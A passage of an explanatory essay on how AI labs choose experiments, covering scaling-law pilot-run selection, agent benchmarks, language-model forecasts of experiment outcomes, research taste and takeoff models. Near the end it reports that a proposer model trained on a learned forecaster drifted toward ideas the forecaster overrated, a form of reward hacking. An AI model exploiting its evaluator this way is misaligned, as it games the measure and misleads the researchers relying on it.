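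The evidence for very large scale-dependent gains is also thin. According to a post in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter, the Transformer estimate extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments and leaves out improvements in data and post-training. Better data may explain much of the progress that others attribute to algorithms, and capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute grew little. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* itself notes that its largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and that better-tuned LSTMs might have scaled better. Nearly all the scale-dependent advances Josephson found were the Transformer and its derivatives, and one or two cases can't show how often small tests lead laboratories to reject a major idea.

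High agreement between small and large runs can't rule out missing an important change. If small runs misrank just one of 1,000 changes, even in every comparison that involves it, only 0.2% of pairwise comparisons are wrong, and the correlation among ordinary changes hardly moves. But if that change were as important as the Transformer, the laboratory would lose more by missing it than it gained from all its correct rankings. Testing promising architectures at two or three sizes reduces this risk somewhat, and choosing which runs to do then becomes a curve-fitting problem.

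### Choosing runs for a known law

A scaling law predicts a large model's performance from pilot runs at different sizes, which can themselves be expensive. *Spend Less, Fit Better* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SL², a method for choosing which pilot runs to pay for when the general form of the law is known and only its parameters are uncertain.

After each result, SL² fits the law again from 64 different starting points. Several sets of parameters may fit the results about equally well and still give different predictions at the target size. SL² keeps each of these solutions along with the uncertainty around it. The total variance of the predictions then has two parts: the uncertainty within each solution and the disagreement between solutions. For every run $x$ that it could buy next, SL² estimates how much the result would reduce each part on average, and picks the run with the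 highest score

$$S(x)=\frac{\Delta V_{\text{within}}(x)+\Delta V_{\text{between}}(x)}{c(x)^{0.4}}$$

where $c(x)$ is the cost of the run. A run that costs 100 times as much as another has to reduce the variance 6.3 times as much to get the same score.

The first term is closely related to the proxy correlation. With a single solution, normal uncertainty and one target prediction, the expected reduction equals the prediction's variance times its squared correlation with the run's result. SL² therefore favors runs that are good proxies for the target and use little compute, and it updates its choice as results come in.

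Li and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks covering 65 laws, using results from completed training runs. They compared it with five other rules. Three were simple: pick at random, pick the cheapest run, or pick at random with a preference for cheap runs. A D-optimal rule chose runs to estimate the parameters as precisely as possible. A V-optimal rule chose runs to reduce the variance of the target prediction, but used only the single best-fitting solution.

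They measured success by $R^2$, which is 1 minus the squared prediction error divided by the variance of the true results. A perfect prediction gives 1, predicting the average every time gives 0, and anything worse is negative. The averages over the eight tasks come to:

| Rule | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
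| Random, favoring cheap runs | −0.32 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| D-optimal | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| V-optimal | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

The budgets were 1%, 5% and 10% of the total cost of the available runs, except in two tasks whose runs had more similar costs, where they were 20%, 35% and 50%. Fitting the law to all the runs gave an average of 0.71.

With a medium budget, SL² predicted far better than random choice with a large one. Like the V-optimal rule, it chooses runs to improve the target prediction rather than the parameter estimates, and most of its advantage comes from this. SL² also keeps track of several solutions, which added little on average but helped in some cases. On one law for learning rates and batch sizes, SL² reached 0.71 with 5% of the budget, compared with 0.57 for the V-optimal rule and 0.16 for the D-optimal rule.

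A tenth of the data can beat all of it because these laws are only approximations. If the model were right and used correctly, more data couldn't hurt. With an approximate law, thousands of cheap runs can make the curve fit better at small sizes and worse at large ones. Li and colleagues found that fitting only the cheaper half of the runs gave an average $R^2$ of 0.32, while fitting only the more expensive half gave 0.61. SL² still beat the more expensive half on six of the eight tasks, so avoiding cheap runs doesn't fully explain its success.

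### Rival laws that agree on cheap runs

SL² starts with the right family of laws, or something close to it. Researchers often don't know the family. Suppose two laws are in the running, with compute $C$ measured in units of the smallest run:

$$L_1=1.9+2\,C^{-0.1},\qquad L_2=3.9\,C^{-0.0456}$$

The first levels off at 1.9, and the second keeps falling towards zero. Both predict a loss of 3.90 at $C=1$ and 3.16 at $C=100$. At $C=10$ they differ by only 0.02, which noise can easily hide. At $C=10^6$, the first predicts 2.40 and the second 2.08.

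One run at 10,000 units would distinguish the two laws, because they differ by 0.13 there. If these were the only two possibilities, it would be more efficient to repeat the run at $C=10$, since about 34 repeats would provide as much evidence for a thirtieth of the compute. But no number of repeats could rule out a third law that matches the first up to $C=100$ and then levels off earlier. That would take a larger run. How much compute a laboratory should use on large pilot runs therefore depends on how sure it is of the law's form, and the experimenter who feels surest may choose the least informative set of runs.

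*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents predict large runs from small ones. Its 30 tasks are built from real training records in 14 sources. In the passive version, an agent gets every available result and must propose a law that predicts larger runs it can't see. In the active version, the agent starts with only a list of runs and their prices. It buys results in batches, revises its law and decides when to stop. The agent has no budget limit, but it knows that the benchmark reports its spending.

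Eight agent systems attempted every task three times in each version. In the passive version, which gave them all the results, their median $R^2$ was between 0.72 and 0.75, so they were almost equally good at finding laws. In the active version, where they had to buy results, the medians ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. A system's passive score hardly predicted its active score. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, had the highest passive score and the second-lowest active one.

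Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the active version with a median score of 0.570 and used a median of 4% of the compute needed for all the runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used 35% and scored 0.514. Two systems with similar scores can thus differ almost ninefold in compute. The comparison is rough because nobody asked the agents to minimize compute, and with only three attempts per task, luck could affect the results a lot. It also doesn't separate the effect of which runs a system chose from the effect of which scaling law it chose.

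### What the agents failed to buy

In 67 active attempts, the agent bought every run, and these attempts scored about as well as the same system's passive attempts. This suggests that the loss in active attempts comes from the choice of runs rather than from buying results one batch at a time. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the agents decided for themselves when to buy every run.

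Most of the decline came from complete failures, meaning attempts that did no better than predicting the average or gave no valid answer. Their share rose from 11% to 32%. About 46% of active attempts still had an $R^2$ above 0.5, down from 72%.

In one failed attempt, an agent running DeepSeek V4 Pro had to predict how image models improve with more training samples, for 22 combinations of architecture and training method. It bought all eight available runs for each of four cheap combinations, but only two early results for each of 14 others. It then assumed that the same exponent applied to all 22 and extrapolated to up to 1,000 times the largest sample count it had bought for a combination. Its $R^2$ was −10.8, and 96% of the squared error came from the 14 combinations with two results. The agent had spent 4.4% of the full cost, about as much as Opus 5.5 typically does. It could have tested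 its assumption by buying a few larger runs among the 14.

Other agents left out whole conditions. An agent running the model Hy4-Preview bought 51 results about batch sizes and learning rates, 30 of them for a batch size of 2. It never bought a result for the lowest learning rate with either of the two largest batch sizes, although the hidden test included both combinations. Its $R^2$ was −83.

Meng and colleagues also tested four rules for choosing runs without an AI agent. They fitted the same law every time, which separates the effect of choosing runs from the effect of choosing a law. Here, a group is a series of runs that differ mainly in scale, such as the runs for a single architecture.

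| Rule | 2% of full cost | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest runs first | −0.81 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Cheapest runs in each group | −1.46 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| Random | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Spread over each group's price range | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The figures are median $R^2$ values, and using all the runs gave 0.46. The two rules with "group" in their names visit the groups in the same order and differ only in which runs they take. Taking the runs that need the least compute covers every group early but is the worst rule at every budget below 100%. Choosing runs from across the compute range works far better on small budgets, because the runs then differ enough in scale to show the slope of the curve. Random choice does about equally well for the same reason.

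The stronger agents beat all four rules and even the fixed law with all the data. Meng and colleagues warn that this result overstates the agents' skill, because the researchers had selected tasks on which the fixed law fails and the agents could choose a better law.

Taking the best of each system's three attempts at every task raises the active medians to between 0.56 and 0.76. DeepSeek V4 Pro reaches 0.76 this way, the same as its best-of-three score with all the data. So the agents can often find a good set of runs and a good law, but not reliably. A laboratory wouldn't know which of three attempts was best without training the large model, but it could compare their predictions at the target size. If they disagree, it could pay for the run on which the rival laws differ most relative to the run's cost. SL² already does this for rival solutions within one family. The price-spread rule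 is a simpler precaution when nobody can list the rival laws.

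## Rank ideas before running them

Even the smallest proxy run uses compute, but researchers reject many ideas without running anything because they know enough about training to expect those ideas to fail. One way to measure this knowledge is to have someone predict the benefit of each idea in advance and compare the predictions with the results.

### The square-root rule

Let $R^2$ be the squared correlation between predictions and true benefits, which is the share of the variance in benefits that the predictions explain. A prediction works like a perfectly measured proxy run. If predictions and benefits are jointly normal, the change with the highest prediction has an expected benefit, measured from the average candidate, of

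$$\mathbb{E}[b_{\text{top prediction}}]=\sqrt{R^2}\;\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i b_i\big]$$

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, state this rule.

A predictor with an $R^2$ of 0.49 achieves 70% of the best idea's gain. In the thousand-change example, that is a gain of 2.27 with no runs. The plain design gains only 1.87 from all 2,000 runs, so the predictor's compute multiplier over it would be infinite.

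The prediction is still useful once the runs begin. A prediction with an $R^2$ of 0.49 is worth 3.8 full-size runs per change, or about 3,800 runs in all, by the formula used earlier for a perfectly measured proxy. Adding two real runs to each change's 3.8 brings its total to 5.8 and the benefit of the pick to 2.50.

The laboratory can do better still by giving 40 runs to each of the 50 changes with the highest predictions. Its pick is then worth about 3.0, compared with 2.32 for the best fixed design that tests one change per run without predictions. With perfect information the pick would be worth 3.24, so designing the runs better could add at most about 8%, much less than it could without good predictions.

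### Predictions of measured outcomes

Bansal and colleagues measured $R^2$ for five language models on eight tasks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. The tasks included estimating taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. For each task, an AI model proposed four changes to a solution from the middle of the leaderboard, then two further changes to each of the four results, and implemented them all. Three models did this on every task, producing 288 ideas, of which 269 remained after excluding failed runs and unusable predictions. The five forecasting models received the task, the current code and score, the idea and the edited code, and predicted the new score.

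The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the others apply their $R^2$ values to the thousand-change example.

| Forecaster | $R^2$ | Direction right | Pick without runs | Equivalent runs per change | Pick after two runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 2.27 | 3.8 | 2.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 2.07 | 2.8 | 2.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 2.00 | 2.5 | 2.35 |
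| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 1.37 | 0.9 | 2.10 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 1.17 | 0.6 | 2.03 |

Prediction accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions reached an $R^2$ of 0.94 on the toxic-comment classification task but only 0.39 on the dog-breed task, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. In a task about predicting which requests for a free pizza succeed, one proposal was to record whether the giver's name is known. This improved the score by 2.75 standard deviations of the changes on that task. Opus 5.5 had predicted a gain of 2.96, and Kimi K3 a loss of 0.54. But Opus 5.5 also expected stronger regularization (a penalty on large weights) to worsen the dog-breed model's score by 1.29 standard deviations, and the score improved by 1.00.

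Bansal and colleagues report that all five models underestimate the size of changes. When they plotted predictions against real changes, the line for Opus 5.5 had a slope of 0.61 rather than 1. A slope below 1 isn't necessarily a mistake. The unforeseeable part of the changes averages zero, so forecasts should be smaller than the real changes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with an $R^2$ of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49.

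A laboratory using the predictions needs the reverse slope, from predictions to real changes, which is $R^2$ divided by the reported slope. For Opus 5.5 this is 0.49/0.61 = 0.80, so a predicted gain of 1 corresponded to a real gain of about 0.8 on average. For the other four models, the real gain was between 0.6 and 0.7. By this measure the predictions overstated the changes. Scaling them down does not change the ranking of ideas, but a laboratory should do it before combining predictions with run results.

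The $R^2$ values may be too high for real selection. To get a wide range of outcomes, Bansal and colleagues asked that half of the ideas make the score worse. These ideas had to look like honest proposals, but a forecaster who can only tell the two halves apart still explains part of the variance. Telling them apart doesn't help a laboratory whose ideas are all meant to improve the score. If the split accounted for a quarter of the variance and Opus 5.5's errors were equally large in both halves, its $R^2$ within each half would be 1 − 0.51/0.75, or 0.32. The pick without runs would fall from 2.27 to 1.83. Testing the top 50 changes 40 times each would still raise the pick to about 2.95, so a filter doesn't have to be very accurate if thorough tests follow.

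Noise has the opposite effect. Each idea was run only once, so even a perfect forecaster of true benefits would have had an $R^2$ below 1, by an unknown amount.

Jaffe and Sherburn measured the noise when they tested predictions on 1,173 experiments from four TasteVal tasks. The forecasters saw the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores. Predicting a repeat of the last score gave an error of 0.61. To estimate the unavoidable error, they repeated 24 experiments nine times each with fresh seeds and got 0.21. The best models had closed about half the gap between the two. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it around October 2030.

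### Language models against human experts

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people at judging which of two competing methods from conference papers had won on more benchmarks. The paper's system combined OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained further on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a search tool for older papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Without this training, GPT-4.1 and several other models did no better than chance.

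Twenty-five researchers with experience in the relevant topics judged 45 pairs of ideas about language processing. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it on average. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The difference is about 1.5 standard errors if the errors were independent, so the system's lead could be luck. Picking the most accurate researcher for each topic after the fact raised the human score to 60%.

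The experts did poorly at judging short summaries of other people's methods, which is weaker evidence about how well researchers choose among their own ideas after months of work on a problem. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a confident opinion as a substitute for a test. The system was right 63.6% of the time on 35 unpublished ideas, whose results it couldn't have seen.

The formula that converted ranking accuracy into a correlation for proxy runs also applies here. An accuracy of 64% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 and a pick worth 1.4 in the thousand-change example, and an accuracy of 77% corresponds to 0.75 and 2.4. These conversions assume that the pairs resemble random pairs from the laboratory's pool. Pairs from published comparisons probably don't, because authors choose which methods to compare and many failed ideas never reach a paper.

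In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) showed that a small model can learn to predict which of two research ideas will perform better. They took pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, using 10,619 for training and 869 for testing. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea whichever one came first, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 20% to 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5.

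The gain didn't transfer well. The original test ideas came from the same leaderboards and years as the training ideas. On 705 pairs from newer leaderboards outside language processing, the best trained model scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. The trained models gave the same answer in both orders for more than 85% of the original test pairs. If the best one was as consistent on the newer pairs, it was right on at most 58% of those it answered consistently. On the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, the best trained model scored higher, at 67.5%.

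### Predictions of what experts prefer

Many research questions have no score to predict. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton therefore tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field rated them from 1 to 5. Four people rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

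At first, researchers agreed with a colleague's preference only 53% of the time. Discussion alone didn't raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But agreement reached 68% for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgments whose ratings differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. The best model, Fable 5, matched 60% of these preferences, and the other models' results were indistinguishable from chance.

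The 77% comes from pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher saw a clear winner, so the 53% is more relevant to how well researchers can rank ordinary proposals. Under the same normal model, 53% agreement implies a correlation of only about 0.09 between two researchers' ratings. If their errors are independent, this is the product of their correlations with the true value, each of which would then be about 0.3. In the thousand-change example, a researcher with that correlation would pick a change worth about 1.0 without running any experiments.

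Experts who often disagree can't all be accurate, but agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, individual experts agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time, while five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time. The experts' majority was right only 49% of the time. Experts can also share a bias, such as the preference for mathematically complex methods that misled the human judges in one of the study's tests. A model that perfectly imitated their preferences would have the same bias.

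When a proposal has no measurable outcome, preferences may be the best evidence available. Baig and colleagues traced 23% of the disagreements to different beliefs about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and experiments could resolve some of these. Another 21% came from weighting importance, tractability and novelty differently, and predicting results can't settle those. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) likewise compares models' choices with the directions that papers' authors proposed, without treating the authors' choices as correct.

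### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997, are the best-known argument that a general search method cannot replace knowledge held before the first run. They assume that every possible assignment of benefits to candidates is equally likely, that results are exact, and that no candidate is tested twice. Under these assumptions, every search method performs equally well on average. For example, a method that always tests something similar to the best result so far does no better than one that always tests something different.

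This follows from symmetry. When every assignment of benefits to candidates is equally likely, the results so far give no information about any untested candidate, so the next benefit the experimenter observes is a fresh draw from the same distribution, whichever candidate they test. The argument holds as long as shuffling the benefits among the candidates never changes an assignment's probability.

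The thousand-change example has this symmetry. If its runs were exact and the laboratory could do only 200 of them, any choice of 200 changes would be worth the same on average. Adapting to results helped earlier because the runs were noisy and the laboratory could choose which changes to test again. The theorem excludes such repeats. Predictions help because a laboratory that has them no longer regards the 1,000 changes as interchangeable.

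Real training isn't symmetric either. Similar learning rates give similar results, and a change that stabilizes one network often stabilizes another. So the theorem doesn't rule out a good general researcher, but it does show that a researcher's advantage has to come from assumptions that match these regularities, and that the same assumptions would be a disadvantage in a world without them.

### What a better prior saves

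A bound on prediction errors puts a number on how much the right assumptions are worth. Suppose an ideal Bayesian, meaning someone who applies Bayes' rule without error, gave the true hypothesis a prior probability of $w$. Their probability for a whole record of results $y$ is the average over all the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. This average includes the true hypothesis with weight $w$, so it can't be smaller than $w$ times the probability under the truth:

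$$p(y)\ \ge\ w\,p_{\text{true}}(y)\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \log_2\frac{p_{\text{true}}(y)}{p(y)}\ \le\ \log_2\frac1w$$

The usual penalty for a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The probability of the record is the product of the forecasts for each run, so the left-hand side of the last inequality is the forecaster's total penalty minus that of a forecaster who knew the truth from the start. This difference is at most minus the logarithm of the prior, no matter how many runs there are or how earlier results affected the choice of later runs.

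If the prior probability $w$ of the truth is one in 1,000, the ideal Bayesian can lose at most 10 bits over an entire research career. If it is one in 20, the limit is 4.3 bits. Halving the prior raises the limit by only one bit, so a mildly wrong prior does little harm. If the prior is zero, there is no limit, because no evidence can convince the experimenter of the truth.

The saving matters because laboratories need runs to gain bits of information. Identifying one of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses took at least 36 of the 80% accurate tests. An experimenter who can already rule out all but 20 needs at least 16. In the thousand-change example, predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.49 provide 0.49 bits about each change, or 486 bits in all, while the plain design's 2,000 runs provide 293.

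The bound holds only if one of the hypotheses is true, which is a strong assumption when nobody knows the right form of a scaling law. It also limits forecasting errors only for the runs that the experimenter does, so it doesn't help in choosing between rival laws that agree on all of those runs.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Researchers get most of this knowledge from earlier experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much records of past runs improve a model's predictions. They collected 2,653 results from nine research settings, ranging from pretraining to speeding up a finished model. In five of these settings, they asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the gains from untested changes, with and without records from the same setting.

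The records raised the average rank correlation between predicted and real gains from 0.51 to 0.77. Under the normal model, this would raise the gain from the change picked without any runs in the thousand-change example from about 1.7 to about 2.6. Records from other settings helped less. In a test on five small language models, they raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 when the forecaster had no results for the model being tested.

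Extra reasoning helped much less than the records did. For one model with 100 million parameters, raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89. Wang and colleagues also compared 13 language models on this task, and the weakest one with records did better than the strongest one without them. Extra reasoning helped more in the study by Bansal and colleagues, where it raised Opus 5.5's $R^2$ from 0.35 to 0.49, but the forecasters in that study had no records to use.

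Records alone can also mislead. One proposed change was a variant of the optimizer Muon for a small model called Nanochat. A simple statistical method found similar changes in the records of other models, most of which had helped, so it predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte of text. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse by 0.036. Without any records, Opus 5 predicted that the change would make it worse by 0.035, presumably because it considered what Nanochat already had.

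The 2,653 results took 171,862 H100-hours, or about 65 each. A laboratory that has run thousands of experiments and kept the results, including the failures, therefore has an advantage over a newcomer with an equally capable AI model. Those results become less useful as training methods change. The successful transfer in this study was between small models of similar kinds.

Records of past runs also help forecast runs that have already started. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed language models the first 20% of real training runs and asked them to forecast the rest. Adding related past runs cut the error on loss curves by 39%, while code execution and literature search added little. In a separate test, where a code change took effect only after the visible part of the run, two models ordered all 36 pairs of runs correctly from a description of the change.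 Picking the run that was ahead was right 46% of the time. No method reliably predicted which runs would eventually fail.

Better predictions help less when real tests follow, because the tests correct many of their mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that in a simulated search with 24 experiments, records from the same setting increased the final gain by 15.8% and records from other settings by 11.6%. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a model rank a research agent's candidates before they were run. This raised the agent's average benchmark score from 0.684 to 0.711, and adding small pilot runs raised it to 0.729. The thousand-change example would lead us to expect modest gains like these, because its two-round plan already gets 2.76 of a possible 3.24 without predictions.

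### Better proposals

The ceiling of 3.24 applies to choosing from a given pool of 1,000 changes. If the benefits in the pool have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the best of 1,000 averages $m+3.24s$. The figures so far use $m=0$ and $s=1$. An experimenter whose ideas are better by 0.48 on average, with the same spread, gets 3.24 from the two-round plan, as much as a clairvoyant could get from the original pool.

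In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, to propose changes to the training of small language models, then ran its proposals on tasks it hadn't seen during training. The table gives gains for ordinary language models in thousandths of a bit per byte.

| Proposer | Average proposal | Best of four | Proposals that did harm |
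|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | −7.9 | 11.4 | 70% |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.5 | 8.8 | 53% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after training | 17.1 | 23.4 | 39% |

Choosing among the untrained model's four proposals with perfect information would have gained 11.4, less than the 17.1 gained by the trained model's average proposal without any selection. For diffusion language models, too, the average proposal after training beat the best of four from before training.

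GPT-6-sol's average proposal was much better than the untrained model's, but its best of four proposals was worse because its proposals varied less. A laboratory that can test several ideas and discard the failures may therefore prefer a proposer with a lower average and a wider spread, though only the average matters if the laboratory has to adopt the first idea it gets.

Choosing better and proposing better are related, because proposers select which of their ideas to write down. If a proposer can judge ideas with an $R^2$ of 0.49 and silently rejects four out of five, the surviving ideas are better by about 1 on average. But if 1,000 ideas survive from about 5,000, the best survivor can't beat the best of the original 5,000, which averages about 3.7. Silent screening therefore raises the ceiling by only about 14%. Larger gains require ideas from a different distribution, which a proposer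 might produce by understanding why a whole family of changes fails and designing one that avoids the problem.

There is little evidence so far that AI systems can supply such ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn used a labeling model to examine the 540 final submissions and about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts, including failed and rejected ones. The model identified no component as new to the literature. Lin and colleagues' large improvement shows that a proposer can get much better without unprecedented ideas, by knowing which known changes suit a given model.

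That knowledge also came from runs. Lin and colleagues estimated that executing every proposal during training would take more than a million GPU-hours, so they used a second language model to predict each proposal's gain based on 100 real results. As the proposer was trained on these predictions, it moved towards ideas whose benefits the forecaster overestimated. When no new results were added to the forecaster's records, its rankings eventually became worse than random. Lin and colleagues kept it useful by regularly running some of the proposals it rated highest and adding the results to its records. A laboratory that ranks its ideas by prediction has the same problem, so it needs to keep testing its top-ranked ideas, and occasionally a rejected one, to check whether the ranking still works.

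## Test claims about a whole laboratory

Forecasters who model a whole laboratory usually combine proposing, choosing, measuring and interpreting into one multiplier for research taste. One prominent example, the AI Futures Model, predicts when AI will automate AI research and how fast progress will be afterwards. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) measures taste by the value a laboratory gets per experiment. The modellers warn that only some of their numbers rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses.

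In the model, research effort is taste $T$ times experiment throughput:

$$RE = T\cdot\big(\alpha\,\tilde C^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)\,\tilde L^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho},\qquad \tilde C = C^{0.65},\quad \rho\approx-0.155$$

Here $C$ is experiment compute and $\tilde L$ is coding labour, reduced to allow for people working in parallel. A negative $\rho$ makes compute and labour complements. Taste is outside the bracket and multiplies the value of every run.

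The model assumes that human taste follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has 3.7, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5. The model places AI systems on the same scale, and their taste rises with effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). A system nine standard deviations above the human median would have a taste of 45 to 50, before applying the model's upper limit on taste. The modellers' survey of 12 people gives some support for this curve, but only within the human range.

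A taste of 3.7 is worth more than 3.7 times as many runs, because compute has diminishing returns in the model. Even with unlimited coding labour, a median researcher would need $3.7^{1/0.65} \approx 7.5$ times the compute to match it.

In the model, a laboratory's taste is the average of its researchers' tastes, which is 1.09 under this distribution. Replacing everyone with copies of the 99.9th-percentile researcher would raise research effort 3.4-fold. But if the best few people already decide what everyone else tests, the laboratory's taste is closer to theirs, and the copies would add less.

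In the thousand-change example, better selection can't produce a multiplier of 3.7. The equal split gets 1.87, and 3.7 times that is 6.9, more than twice the value of perfect information. A gap that large would require that the median researcher does far worse than the equal split, that top researchers propose better ideas, or that benefits have fat tails.

### When taste feeds on itself

The model also allows improvements in taste alone to accelerate progress. Let $S$ be software efficiency and $\beta$ the rate at which further gains become harder to find. The growth rate of $S$ is proportional to $S^{-\beta}$ times research effort. If compute and labour stay fixed and taste grows as $S^m$, the growth rate is proportional to

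$$S^{\,m-\beta}$$

which rises as software improves if $m$ is greater than $\beta$. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls this a taste-only singularity. With the parameters preferred by Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, it has a 38% chance of happening.

This result requires taste to keep growing as a power of efficiency. Choosing better from a fixed pool of experiments can't sustain that growth, because the value of perfect information caps the gain, so the pool would have to keep improving too. Taste also depends on experience from past runs, which a laboratory with fixed compute can't gather much faster, so $m$ is smaller than it would be if taste came from thinking alone.

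The 2026 follow-ups don't test the taste curve directly. Three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project reported that it had shortened its timelines. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, presents a simplified version of the model with deliberately conservative assumptions in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Most simulations of the simplified version give a 300- to 3,000-fold increase in research output by 2035. They include growth in compute, so this range doesn't show how much more researchers could get from the same runs.

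### The best of T experiments

An earlier simulation for *AI 2027*, a scenario the same group published in April 2025, modelled taste more concretely. *Pseudocode for the model* describes a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own running time, working time and expected gain in algorithmic efficiency. A team with taste $T$ draws $T$ experiments at random and runs the one with the highest gain per unit of serial time, meaning time that can't overlap with other work.

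The team knows the expected gain of each of the $T$ experiments before running any. If we ignore differences in time, its gain is therefore the expected maximum of $T$ draws. If benefits are normal with mean 0, this is 1.54 standard deviations for a taste of $T = 10$ and 3.24 for $T = 1{,}000$, so a hundredfold increase in taste only about doubles the gain.

Better taste in choosing experiments helps more when the distribution of their benefits has a fatter tail. In the table, $s$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the benefit when the benefit is lognormal, and $a$ is the exponent when it follows a power law.

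| Distribution of benefits | Gain at taste 1,000 relative to taste 10 | Taste needed for 50 times the gain at taste 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.1 | A number with nearly 1,300 digits |
| Power law, $a=3$ | 4.6 | About 1.3 million |
| Lognormal, $s=1$ | 4.9 | About 50 million |
| Power law, $a=2$ | 9.9 | About 26,000 |
| Lognormal, $s=2$ | 18 | About 8,000 |

Whether a superhuman researcher could choose experiments 50 times as valuable depends largely on how the value of ideas is distributed. If the benefits follow a normal distribution, selection alone could never achieve that gain.

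The simulation draws its variables from lognormal distributions, but progress may still lack a fat tail. Each completed experiment multiplies total efficiency by a factor, so progress in doublings is the logarithm of that factor. If the factor is lognormal, as in the pseudocode, its logarithm is normal. Raising taste from 10 to 1,000 would then only about double progress per experiment, at least if the median experiment leaves efficiency unchanged. If the factor minus 1 is lognormal instead, the fat tail remains.

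The other generous assumption is perfect foresight. If benefits are normally distributed, a forecaster with an $R^2$ of 0.49, the best result in the Kaggle tests, would have to consider about 45 ideas to match a perfect forecaster choosing from 10, and more than 300,000 to match one choosing from 1,000.

### The dispute over a tenfold cap

Suppose a laboratory had unlimited AI researchers but no more compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Tom Davidson, examines this case with a formula like the bracket above. Economists call it a CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution. With both inputs set to 1 today and a negative $\rho$, unlimited labour raises the speed of progress to at most

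$$\lim_{L\to\infty}\big(\alpha+(1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}=\alpha^{1/\rho}$$

If compute and labour have equal weight, the cap on the speedup is 32-fold at $\rho=-0.2$, tenfold at $-0.3$ and 5.7-fold at $-0.4$. The speedup approaches this cap slowly as labour increases. At $\rho=-0.3$, ten times the labour gives a 2.6-fold speedup, and a thousand times gives 6.8-fold.

The case for a low cap is that researchers already ask for more compute. They can learn only so much from a given set of runs, however many people plan them, and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. A low cap also fits the common experience that researchers think of ideas faster than they get results.

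Critics reply by imagining a company with a leading laboratory's compute, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as that laboratory's median one. Such a company would surely progress much more slowly, perhaps at a tenth of the speed. If so, it would be an odd coincidence for the benefits of faster and better thinking to run out at exactly today's human level.

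A defender of the cap can answer that the slow company would be short of labour, because its staff couldn't write enough code to use their compute. Real laboratories spend heavily on both researchers and chips, so on this view today's balance between the two is an observed fact and needn't be a coincidence. But if the slow company were that short of labour, extra compute should be almost worthless to it. That is hard to believe, because even a simple automated search over network designs could make use of more compute.

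The critics argue from history that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by roughly eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while the number of researchers has grown by three or four. If compute and researchers were strong complements, either extra researchers would have been nearly useless in 2012 or extra compute would be nearly useless now, and neither seems true.

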